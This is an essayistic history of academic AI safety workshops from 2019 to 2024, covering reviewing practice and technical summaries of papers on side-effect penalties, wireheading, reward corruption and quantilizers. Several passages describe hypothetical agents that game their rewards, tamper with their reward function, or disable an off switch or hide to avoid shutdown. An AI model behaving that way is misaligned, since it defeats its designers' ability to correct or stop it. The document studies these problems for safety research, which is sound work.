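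The committee for the 2020 workshop had 18 days to review 45 submissions, from the extended deadline of November 20, 2019, to December 8, when authors were due to hear.

The organizers published the accepted papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series. Their 2020 call said that CEUR-WS is archival in the sense that nobody can remove a paper once it is published, and compared it to a preprint server. Authors could present an accepted paper but keep it out of the proceedings, and some probably did. This option was important because reviewers at another conference might not have agreed that CEUR-WS was like a preprint server. Four papers in SafeAI's *Program* for 2022 are not in dblp's list of the proceedings, *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*. One is *Near-Term AI as an Existential Risk Factor*, a poster by Ben Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen that is probably the closest of that year's papers to forum concerns.

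### Sessions with appointed critics

The organizers of SafeAI and AISafety grouped talks by topic and followed each group with a debate, whereas many workshops allow only one or two questions after each short talk. In 2021 each presenter had ten minutes. One or more discussants then critically reviewed all the papers in the session, and the presenters, discussants and audience debated them together.

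How much criticism an author got depended on the timetable. In 2022 the session on bias, fairness and value alignment had 55 minutes for three papers, and the session on interpretability had 25 minutes for two. If the talks again took ten minutes each, the first session had 25 minutes left for debate and the second had five.

The choice of discussants brought the two sides of the workshop together. Mallah was a critic for the session on value alignment. Bucknall, who had presented the poster on existential risk, helped to criticize four papers on safe reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. A researcher from the Naval Postgraduate School critiqued papers about testing. Forum researchers had few other chances to get a public critique from a professional in another field. One weakness of the system was that, in a small workshop, the critics were often authors or organizers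 too. Huang, for example, was one of two discussants for a session that included a paper he had co-written.

Organizers submitted work to SafeAI in other years as well. Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others wrote a survey of safety-relevant characteristics of AI that was a candidate for best paper in 2019. Peter Eckersley's argument that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function was also a candidate, so the committee was at least willing to shortlist a philosophical alignment paper. The prize went to an IBM team for a method for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. In 2020, according to SafeAI, the committee named five candidates and participants voted for two, both on uncertainty in machine learning.

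### Who reviewed the papers

The 2021 and 2023 prefaces list every programme committee member and their employer. Espinoza and colleagues list 55 people for 2021, including the eight organizers. Pedroza and colleagues list 53 for 2023, not counting that year's organizers or steering committee. The table excludes the organizers in both years and counts Francesca Rossi, who had posts at IBM and the University of Padova, under IBM.

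| Employer | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 21 | 20 |
| Public and nonprofit research or testing bodies | 9 | 15 |
| Vehicle, aerospace and defence companies | 4 | 9 |
| Technology companies and consultancies | 12 | 9 |
| AI policy nonprofits | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 53 |

Stuart Russell and Rossi served in both years, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind served in 2021. An alignment researcher would notice these names first, but they served alongside people from Renault, Airbus, DENSO, NVIDIA and Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organization. By 2023, people from BMW, Audi, Thales, NASA and LNE, the French national testing laboratory, had joined them. Many of those from universities were also engineers, such as Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who works on the safety of self-driving cars.

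At two reviews each, the 44 submissions in 2021 required 88 reviews, fewer than two per committee member. The organizers could therefore have sent most papers to someone who knew the subject, but the prefaces don't list who reviewed each paper.

*Enter the Matrix*, a 2019 paper by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, addresses the shutdown problem in agents that learn by reward. It proposes that when an operator presses the shutdown button, the system should switch the agent's sensors and controls over to a simulation, where the agent goes on collecting reward and so has nothing to gain by protecting itself from the button. An engineer who has worked on emergency stops would want to know what happens if the switchover fails halfway, or if the agent can detect a difference between the simulation and the real world. A reviewer could ask these excellent questions without having read any forum posts.

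Such a reviewer could also tell whether a paper defines its failure clearly and whether the tests match the claim. Specialists in formal verification, such as Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College, could check a proof. I expect the pool was weaker on novelty, because a reviewer who doesn't follow the Alignment Forum wouldn't know if someone had proposed the same idea there two years earlier and a commenter had found the flaw. Experience with braking systems also doesn't help much in judging whether a far more capable agent would behave as a paper assumes. Russell, Krakovna and a few others could judge that, but Krakovna and Mark Nitzberg, of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had left the committee by 2023.

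### The forum-style papers of 2021 and 2023

About four of the 24 papers and posters accepted in 2021 were forum-style. Three were full papers, by Jakub Tětek and colleagues, David Lindner and colleagues, and Gavin Leech and colleagues. The fourth was a poster by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh on measuring side effects in SafeLife, a simulated environment that Carroll Wainwright and Eckersley had presented at SafeAI the year before.

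Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak studied whether an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its goals, a question MIRI's researchers had worked on for years. Earlier theoretical work had found that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* shows that this result does not hold for an agent that sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best available.

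The reason lies in discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every step it has to wait, and overlooks any loss smaller than ε in its total. A loss of size L that arrives t steps from now counts as only γᵗL, so the agent overlooks it whenever

L < ε / γᵗ

With γ = 0.9, it will accept a loss of up to about 8.2ε at t = 20 and about 194ε at t = 50. An agent that can't modify itself does little harm this way, because it reconsiders when the time comes, sees the undiscounted loss and avoids it. But an agent that has already rewritten itself to take the bad action won't reconsider, so the possible damage grows exponentially with time. Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent instead had a somewhat wrong goal, a wrong model of the world or a wrong discount rate.

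SafeAI's reviewers could easily follow this argument, because small tolerances that compound into large errors are a familiar problem in engineering. But few people on the committee had any special knowledge of whether real systems will modify themselves in the way the model describes.

Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans reviewed impact regularizers, penalties that discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Much of this work grew out of forum discussion, including posts by Alex Turner. In its general form the agent maximizes

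R(s) − λ d(s, b)

where R is the reward for the task in state s, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each choice can go wrong. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. In the baseline the vase is broken. Once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* sorts such problems by the design choice that causes them and notes which ones existing methods solve. On this subject the 2021 committee was unusually strong. Krakovna had developed one of the main methods, and another member, Sandhya Saisubramanian, gave an invited talk on side effects at the same workshop.

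*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, by Leech, Nandi Schoots and Joar Skalse, is a less clear case. It compares deep learning with inductive logic programming, an older method in which a program learns explicit logical rules from examples. The comparison includes how easily people can verify, edit and understand what each kind of system has learned. Inductive logic programming did not come from the forums, and the paper counts mainly because of its authors' connections to them. Skalse had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 paper that also appeared as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. Engineers might have found *Safety Properties* the easiest of the three papers to assess, since they already ask the same questions about ordinary software.

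Only one of the 28 papers and posters in 2023 clearly qualifies, and only if Russell's centre at Berkeley counts as one of the research groups around the forums. Peter Barnett, who had presented a poster with Burden in 2022, wrote *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* with Rachel Freedman, Justin Svegliato and Russell. They studied systems that learn what people want by asking them to compare two examples of behaviour, and how such a system should choose whom to ask when some people make more mistakes than others.

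Their surprising result is that the less reliable teacher is often the more informative one. In the usual model, a teacher prefers option A to option B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R is the true value of each option and β measures how reliable the teacher is. A perfect teacher picks A every time, whether it is slightly better or vastly better, so the system learns the order of the options and nothing about the distance between them. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if it is better by 0.5, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. With enough answers, the system can work out the size of the gap from how often the teacher errs. This depends on knowing β, and on mistakes that really do become rarer as the gap widens, which is a lot to assume about human beings.

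None of these four papers seems to have reached a main track under the same title. Later in 2023, Freedman, Svegliato and Russell continued the research on multiple teachers, joined by Kyle Wray, but that work was a successor with new results, so it doesn't count as a conversion.

The count fell from four papers to one, but these numbers are small and depend on borderline cases. A 2023 paper by Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gabriel Kreiman on attacking trained agents could also count under a looser definition. The organizers had not narrowed the workshop's scope, and in 2023 they gave alignment its own panel, with Russell, Nitzberg and the Chinese AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu. A more likely reason for the drop is that forum researchers had other venues by then, including a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety two months earlier.

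### AAAI after SafeAI

The Washington meeting was SafeAI's fifth edition. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference*, by Alon, Annunziata and colleagues, names 49 workshops, and SafeAI is not among them. Three of the 49 covered parts of SafeAI's subject, and AAAI had by then also opened a main-conference track on alignment.

The Workshop on Datasets and Evaluators of AI Safety was the closest to SafeAI's engineering side. Peter Mattson, president of the benchmarking organization MLCommons, presented AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, also spoke at the workshop and argued that too much attention to speculative future harms could distract people from present ones such as bias. AI Governance: Alignment, Morality, and Law had alignment in its title, but its invited speakers talked about regulation, governance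 tools and data protection. The third workshop was Post-Singularity Symbiosis: Preparing for a World with Superintelligence. SafeAI's founders would probably have avoided such a title in 2019 because they had many carmakers and certification specialists to persuade.

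## AISafety at IJCAI, 2019 to 2024

AISafety, the sister workshop of SafeAI, first met at IJCAI in Macao on August 11 and 12, 2019, with sponsorship from CSER. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists eight editors, four of whom had also edited SafeAI's proceedings that January. In the call for papers, the organizers promised each submission two or three reviewers and a decision within three weeks of the deadline. They reserved the second day for invited talks and panels on what they called the AI Safety Landscape.

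dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* lists 13 papers with talks and seven posters. Six of these 20 (30%) were forum-style, a larger share than at SafeAI in 2021 (about 17%) or 2023. Four of the six made up an entire session on the safety of reinforcement learning. The session on value alignment drew more on machine ethics and included a study of how people judge moral dilemmas in driving.

### The robot and the vase

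Two papers in the reinforcement learning session dealt with side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that is rewarded only for how quickly it gets from one point to another. A vase stands on the shortest path, so the robot walks into it and breaks it. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need one for everything else the robot might break.

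Both papers reduce the task reward by a penalty for changing the world. They don't forbid all irreversible changes, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. If the designers set the weight of the penalty well, the robot will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a second or two.

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the robot can no longer do. Their penalty, relative reachability, compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*:

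d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from *s* to *x*. R is 1 if the robot is already at *x*, less if the trip takes time, and 0 if the trip is impossible. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at other goals the robot might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any action *a* that changes how well it could pursue them:

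P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ P(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is now the task reward. Dividing by the last sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different environments. Relative reachability counts only losses, while Turner and colleagues count gains as well.

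Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all four states. If it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, the current state and the one with both broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4. An older measure depends only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

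The improvement is smaller than it looks because each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With ten vases, the same arithmetic adds 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and less than 0.001 for the tenth, though the owner would probably mind losing the tenth about as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this if the weights were well chosen.

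### Compared with what?

Much of the odd behaviour in this research comes from the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the robot takes a dish off the belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot has a reason to put a vase it rescued from a conveyor belt back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues later discussed this problem at SafeAI.

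Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. The robot then receives one penalty for moving the vase, at the moment it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline when they revised their paper. They also point out that the penalty would not discourage a car on a winding road from spilling its passenger's coffee, because doing nothing would mean crashing, which would spill the coffee anyway.

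Penalizing gains is meant to address the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility*. A robot that expects somebody to switch it off can keep all its abilities by hiding. Hiding is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains may also discourage the robot from making improvements that people would welcome.

### Results on small grids

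Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi restaurant, the vase on the belt and a board where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route on the box board pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and their version of the attainable utility penalty both scored close to the best possible on all three boards. The older measure failed the box test with every baseline because pushing the box in any direction is irreversible and so receives the maximum penalty.

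Only the box board is a good test of whether a penalty prevents damage. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 out of 1 in the restaurant and 0.98 with the vase, so those boards mainly test whether a penalty causes new problems. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty on each board and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Designers who could measure those preferences that exactly outside a gridworld would have little need for the penalty.

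Turner and colleagues used five boards. On three of them the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, or disabling its off switch. On the fourth it should rescue a vase without putting it back on the belt, and on the fifth it should leave a moving pallet alone. They also removed one design choice at a time to see which ones mattered. These are their results:

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
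|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

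The results support the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains more than they support attainable utility itself. Attainable utility passed all five boards and relative reachability passed three, but Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with the never-acted baseline and a penalty on losses only. Their own method failed the same two boards as relative reachability when they gave it those settings one at a time. They expect that relative reachability would pass all five with the settings they chose for attainable utility.

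The clearer advantage of attainable utility is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in any large environment, while attainable utility requires only one value function for each auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues generated 30 random goals for each trial and found that even five were enough. Although these goals are unrelated to crates, a crate stuck in a corner reduces the agent's options under nearly all of them.

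The off switch shows why the agent has to plan ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of only 1, so the simple version of the agent disables the switch. The full version compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The difference is very large because the agent is still running in the first case but switched off in the second. To make this comparison, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of the board, which real robots don't have.

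The weight λ also needs to be set carefully. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and the scaled penalty for finishing equals λ. With the default of 0.67, a task worth 1 leaves a net reward of 0.33. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, and if λ is too small, it goes back to pushing the crate into the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering λ until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the same problem by adjusting λ while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

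### From Turner's posts to a conference paper

Turner had proposed the method in a long LessWrong post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, in September 2018, five months before the preprint of *Conservative Agency*. The version in the post already compared acting with doing nothing across many other goals. Its agent planned over whole histories of actions and observations, and a check called intent verification was meant to catch plans that gamed the penalty. *Conservative Agency* omits this check and restates the penalty for a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reviewers in the field could then compare the method with existing ones. Turner and colleagues also prove that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, settles on stable values when it uses the penalty.

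The paper doesn't attribute ideas to individual authors, so any account of what each co-author contributed is partly guesswork. Prasad Tadepalli was a professor at Oregon State University, where Turner was a doctoral student. Hadfield-Menell had led the work on *The Off-Switch Game*. *Conservative Agency* presents reward design as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward, see what the agent does and correct their mistake. The agent's job is therefore to avoid damage that would make the correction useless. This framing is close to Hadfield-Menell's earlier research, which treated a stated reward only as evidence of what its designers want, and may well have come from him. It also gives readers who have never worried about superintelligence a reason to care about side effects.

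The two groups knew each other's work well before the Macao workshop. Turner and colleagues thank Krakovna for feedback in their paper, and Krakovna and colleagues thank Turner in theirs. Krakovna's group took the stepwise baseline from Turner's work, and Turner's attainable utility penalty builds on the first version of Krakovna's relative reachability. They exchanged these ideas through preprints and drafts, so much of the useful criticism had presumably happened before the workshop put the two papers in the same session.

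### Tampering with the reward

The other two papers in the session were about faulty rewards. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) offers a common notation for proposals that researchers had described in quite different terms. In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximize, and arrows for causes. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

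In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a physical device has to compute the reward. Their diagram has an arrow from the agent's action to the reward function and another from the function to the reward. The agent can therefore score well by altering the function and ignoring the task, which researchers call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the name to experiments on rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains instead of looking for food. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues diagram an agent that predicts the results of each plan and scores them with its present reward function, so rewriting the function doesn't raise a plan's score.

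*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that extending the notation to indifference methods, including the one in *Corrigibility*, was much harder than expected. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams of a rational agent's incentives do not reveal problems such as limited reasoning or misleading inputs.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, a poster by Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami, classified the ways an agent that is part of its environment can interfere with its own reward. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI had made such embedded agents a popular subject on the Alignment Forum the year before.

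In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent can detect a false reward by itself. In general it can't, so they assumed that true rewards change gradually between neighbouring states, while false ones differ sharply from those around them. On their first board, the reward in one corner appears to be 11, although the reward in the square beside it is 7. If true rewards can differ by at most 1 between neighbouring squares, these two can't both be true. The algorithm marks the corner as corrupt and replaces its reward with the lowest value consistent with the trusted squares. That value is 6, because it can be at most 1 below the neighbouring 7 and no other trusted square requires a higher value. The true reward is also 6.

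An ordinary agent on this board headed for the corner and earned a true reward of 48, although the reward it observed was 73. The agent with the algorithm earned 64, as much as an agent given the true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many practice runs. It did equally well on a board where the best route had to cross corrupt squares, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The weak point is the assumption that only false rewards change sharply. The algorithm would miss a false reward that rises gently, and it would mistake a true reward that drops sharply, as at the edge of a cliff, for a false one.

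The last of the six, a poster by Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, returns to side effects with a cat in place of the vase. A robot learns how good each situation is for itself, then imagines swapping places with the cat and uses its own experience to judge the cat's position. A selfishness setting β decides how much each counts:

target = β × own value + (1 − β) × value after the swap

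At β = 1 this is ordinary learning. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but learned more slowly, partly because a selfish robot could remove the only danger in the room by getting rid of the cat. Bussmann and colleagues had to tell the robot where the cat was at all times and build the swap by hand. The method also assumes that the cat dislikes the same things as the robot. That is reasonable for collisions, but not for needs the robot doesn't share, such as food and sleep.

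### What became of the six papers

Only Turner's paper was itself later published at a conference. It appeared as *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* at the 2020 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which had grown out of AAAI's ethics workshop. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes it as a chapter under the same title. Two other papers had follow-up papers at main conferences.

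| Workshop paper | Later work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Longer title, AI, Ethics, and Society 2020; also *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, NeurIPS 2020 | Conversion and successor |
| Krakovna and colleagues | *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, NeurIPS 2020 | Successor |
| Everitt and colleagues | *Agent Incentives*, AAAI 2021 | Successor |
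| Mancuso and colleagues | None known | Neither |
| Majha and colleagues | None known | Neither |
| Bussmann and colleagues | None known | Neither |

The successor papers contain substantial new work. Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff moved attainable utility from the gridworlds to SafeLife, the environment Wainwright and Eckersley presented at SafeAI, and found that a single random auxiliary goal could be enough. Krakovna's group rewarded the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. *Agent Incentives* is the loosest match, because it proves results about when a diagram implies an incentive and builds more directly on another 2019 paper by Everitt.

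Little evidence suggests that the workshop itself made the difference. Turner's preprint came out almost six months before the meeting, and its authors already had feedback from some of the people best placed to give it. The workshop reviews could have improved the later version, but the record doesn't show that they did. The three papers that advanced beyond the workshop came from DeepMind or had a professor among the authors. The other three had less institutional support, although Lehman worked at Uber's AI laboratory. Mancuso's group included an independent researcher and employees of two small companies, and Bussmann was a student at Amsterdam. Some of these authors may have been aiming for a workshop paper, which is a respectable goal. Lindner, one of Mancuso's co-authors, returned two years later with the survey of impact regularizers at SafeAI.

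### From twenty papers to eight

dblp's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* records an edition every year from 2019 to 2023. The second should have met in Yokohama in 2020, but took place online in January 2021. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* lists 16 papers, at least two of them close to forum research. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote about systems that learn a person's goals from choices but misjudge which options the person had. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a way to extract money from anyone who follows causal decision theory, the view that a decision-maker should consider only what an act brings about. Their paper converted, in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, which is a reminder that a main track isn't the natural destination for every paper.

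Alignment then became less visible in the workshop's programme. None of the session titles in CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (2021) mentions alignment or reinforcement learning, and one is about certification. In 2023 AISafety merged its programme with that of a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, though each committee still chose its own papers. The organizers wrote in Safe RL's *AI Safety* that together they could offer a more compelling programme, but dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* lists only nine papers.

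The 2024 workshop, in Jeju, South Korea, accepted eight of 11 submissions (73%). In *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) thank 41 reviewers, almost four per submission. They say the workshop focused particularly on reinforcement learning that year, but none of the eight papers was about it, and none was forum-style. Most dealt with the reliability of neural networks, and others with privacy or detecting AI-written text.

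The committee rejected only three papers, so strict reviewing can't explain the lack of alignment research. Forum researchers had mostly stopped submitting, even though the 2024 AISafety call for papers still listed side effects, corrigibility and reward hacking as topics.

Travel is one possible reason. In the 2024 call, the organizers required attendance in person, in capitals, and told authors not to count on presenting online. That must have put off some people used to remote conferences. But the 2019 organizers had also required an author of every accepted paper to attend, and they still filled a programme of 20 papers in Macao.

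The paper formats also changed. In 2019 a position paper could be two to four pages long. By 2021 the expected length of an AISafety paper was four to six pages, and in 2024 it was five to seven, including references. This made the workshop less convenient for someone with a short argument, though it wouldn't have been a problem for anyone with a finished experiment.

Competition from other workshops seems the most likely reason the programme shrank. By 2024 alignment researchers could take their work to workshops at NeurIPS and ICML, where they would meet more of the people who trained large language models. NeurIPS workshops also had simpler rules about republishing work, whereas AISafety put accepted papers in its permanent proceedings unless their authors opted out. The timing fits, since the programme had already shrunk by 2023, before the strict attendance rule of 2024. But it is unclear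 where the missing authors went, and IJCAI may just have mattered less to them than it had in 2019.

AISafety is not on IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 or 2026, so the series seems to have ended after six editions. The 2026 list still includes workshops on safe AI agents, robust generative AI, the safety of AI-generated content, trustworthy AI and safe physical AI, each covering part of what AISafety had tried to cover in one workshop.

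## The SafeML workshop at ICLR 2019

A third AI safety workshop, Safe Machine Learning (SafeML), met at ICLR in New Orleans on May 6, 2019, between the first SafeAI that January and the first AISafety that August. This was the first year ICLR held separate workshops on particular topics instead of a single track for all workshop papers. About 100 people came, and Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety.

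The organizers divided the field into three areas: specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling what it does). Their call for papers, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, listed reward hacking and side effects under specification, next to fairness, and interruptibility, the subject of *The Off-Switch Game*, under assurance, next to privacy and interpretability. Alignment researchers could therefore present their problems as part of ordinary machine learning. Silvia Chiappa, another organizer, and Jan Leike used the same three areas in a tutorial that summer, ICML's *Safe Machine Learning*.

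### Organizers and reviewers

Four of the eight organizers worked at DeepMind: Krakovna, Chiappa, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang. The others were Adrian Weller, who had helped run the Reliable Machine Learning workshops; Christina Heinze-Deml of ETH Zürich; and the doctoral students Adrià Garriga-Alonso of Cambridge and Andrew Trask of Oxford. None of the eight seems to have been a professor at the time, but as a group they were more senior than the organizers of the 2017 NIPS workshop.

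The organizers first asked for abstracts of up to four pages with the authors' names included. By the final deadline, March 1, they were asking for anonymous papers of up to eight pages, for double-blind review. Authors received decisions three weeks later. SafeML had no formal proceedings, and authors could submit the same work elsewhere at the same time.

ICLR lists 44 people who appear to have been the reviewers. About a quarter worked on alignment, including Leike, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Tom Everitt, so a forum-style paper was more likely than at SafeAI to reach someone who knew the earlier discussion. The field was small enough that some reviewers were also authors. Leike and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield each co-wrote one of the alignment papers that SafeML accepted. Three organizers also wrote emergency reviews.

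### Five papers out of 35

SafeML accepted 35 papers, and Krakovna counted five (14%) as long-term safety or value alignment. Of the other 30, 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Five were about interpretability, and the remaining 11 covered safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy.

Krakovna attributes the skew to the submissions, because half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. This is consistent with the 14 of 30 (47%), but it explains only the mix of near-term papers. To tell whether the reviewers disfavoured alignment, we would need to know how many alignment papers they rejected, and the organizers do not seem to have published that.

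The acceptance rate for alignment papers can't be worked out from the programme alone, because it depends on how many were submitted. Suppose SafeML had received 70 submissions. If eight were about alignment, the reviewers accepted 63% of those and 48% of the rest. If 20 were, they accepted 25% of the alignment papers and 60% of the rest. The programme would contain the same five alignment papers in both cases. Even a low acceptance rate wouldn't prove bias, because the alignment papers might have been weaker.

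The organizers gave alignment a prominent place at the workshop. The ICLR schedule lists invited talks by Dylan Hadfield-Menell on formalizing value alignment, Cynthia Rudin on interpretability and Ian Goodfellow on adversarial examples. One of the three talks on accepted papers was also about alignment. Panellists suggested that an agent gaming its reward is in effect finding adversarial examples for its reward function, which would give researchers in alignment and adversarial examples a shared problem. They also warned that a solution to the near-term version of this problem might not be general enough for value alignment.

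### Quantilizers

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested an idea that Jessica Taylor had introduced at AAAI's 2016 ethics workshop. An agent that maximizes a flawed score will often choose an action whose score is badly wrong, because a large error can put an action at the top. A quantilizer instead starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely the person is to take each. It ranks these actions by score and samples at random from the top share *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the person might take.

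Because the quantilizer fits all its choices into a share *q* of the base distribution, it can't take any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the person would. For any harm *c* that is never negative, this gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

where D is the base distribution and Q is the quantilizer's.

MIRI gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader would choose a plan that crashes the market once in 10,000 decisions, and that a crash costs $1 billion. The trader's expected harm is $100,000 per decision. If the plan is among the most profitable tenth, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses it once in 1,000 decisions, for an expected harm of $1 million, ten times the trader's. If the plan is outside the top tenth, the quantilizer never chooses it. A maximizer chooses it every time if it is the most profitable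 plan available. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the trader's even though its goal doesn't penalize crashes.

A quantilizer's protection weakens when it makes many separate choices. Suppose a disaster requires three bad steps in a row, and a person would take each with probability 0.1, and so all three with probability 0.001. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses each step separately might take all three with certainty, making the disaster 1,000 times as likely. Carey avoids this by applying the definition to whole strategies.

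Carey also shows when the guarantee fails. True performance is the stated reward U plus a hidden part I, which covers whatever the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −*k* over the human demonstrations, the quantilizer's true performance is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. But suppose the hidden part is +100 for half the demonstrations and −100 for the other half, so that they look harmless on average. If the bad half scores higher on the stated reward, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will copy only that half. When the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

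For the experiments, Carey changed the rewards in three standard test games so that agents could score well without doing what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring portion of recorded human play. Carey compared them with an imitator that learned from all the recorded play and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the stated reward.

| Game | Stated reward | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
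|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise little different |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

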